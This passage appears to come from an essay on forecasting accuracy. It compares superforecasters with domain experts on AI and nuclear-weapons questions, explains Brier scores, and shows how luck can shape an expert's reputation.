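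Part of the explanation may be that 38 questions are too few, and that many of them had nothing to do with AI. Someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen doesn't necessarily understand how an AI system might escape human control. More evidence will come in 2030, when further questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If it happens, the experts will score 0.83 on that question and the superforecasters 0.98, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will be ahead by only 0.008.

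There is some evidence that forecasting skill can extend to long-range questions. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other educated people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that the specialists were more accurate, even at 25 years, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). But specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on their own subject, so long-term skill in one field does not guarantee it in another. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, so the specialists' advantage came from years of earlier study rather than from work they did to improve their scores.

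The same study shows how much a reputation for judging catastrophes can depend on luck. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 per cent. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the next hundred years, 40 and 42 per cent, so their records would not have helped anyone choose between them.
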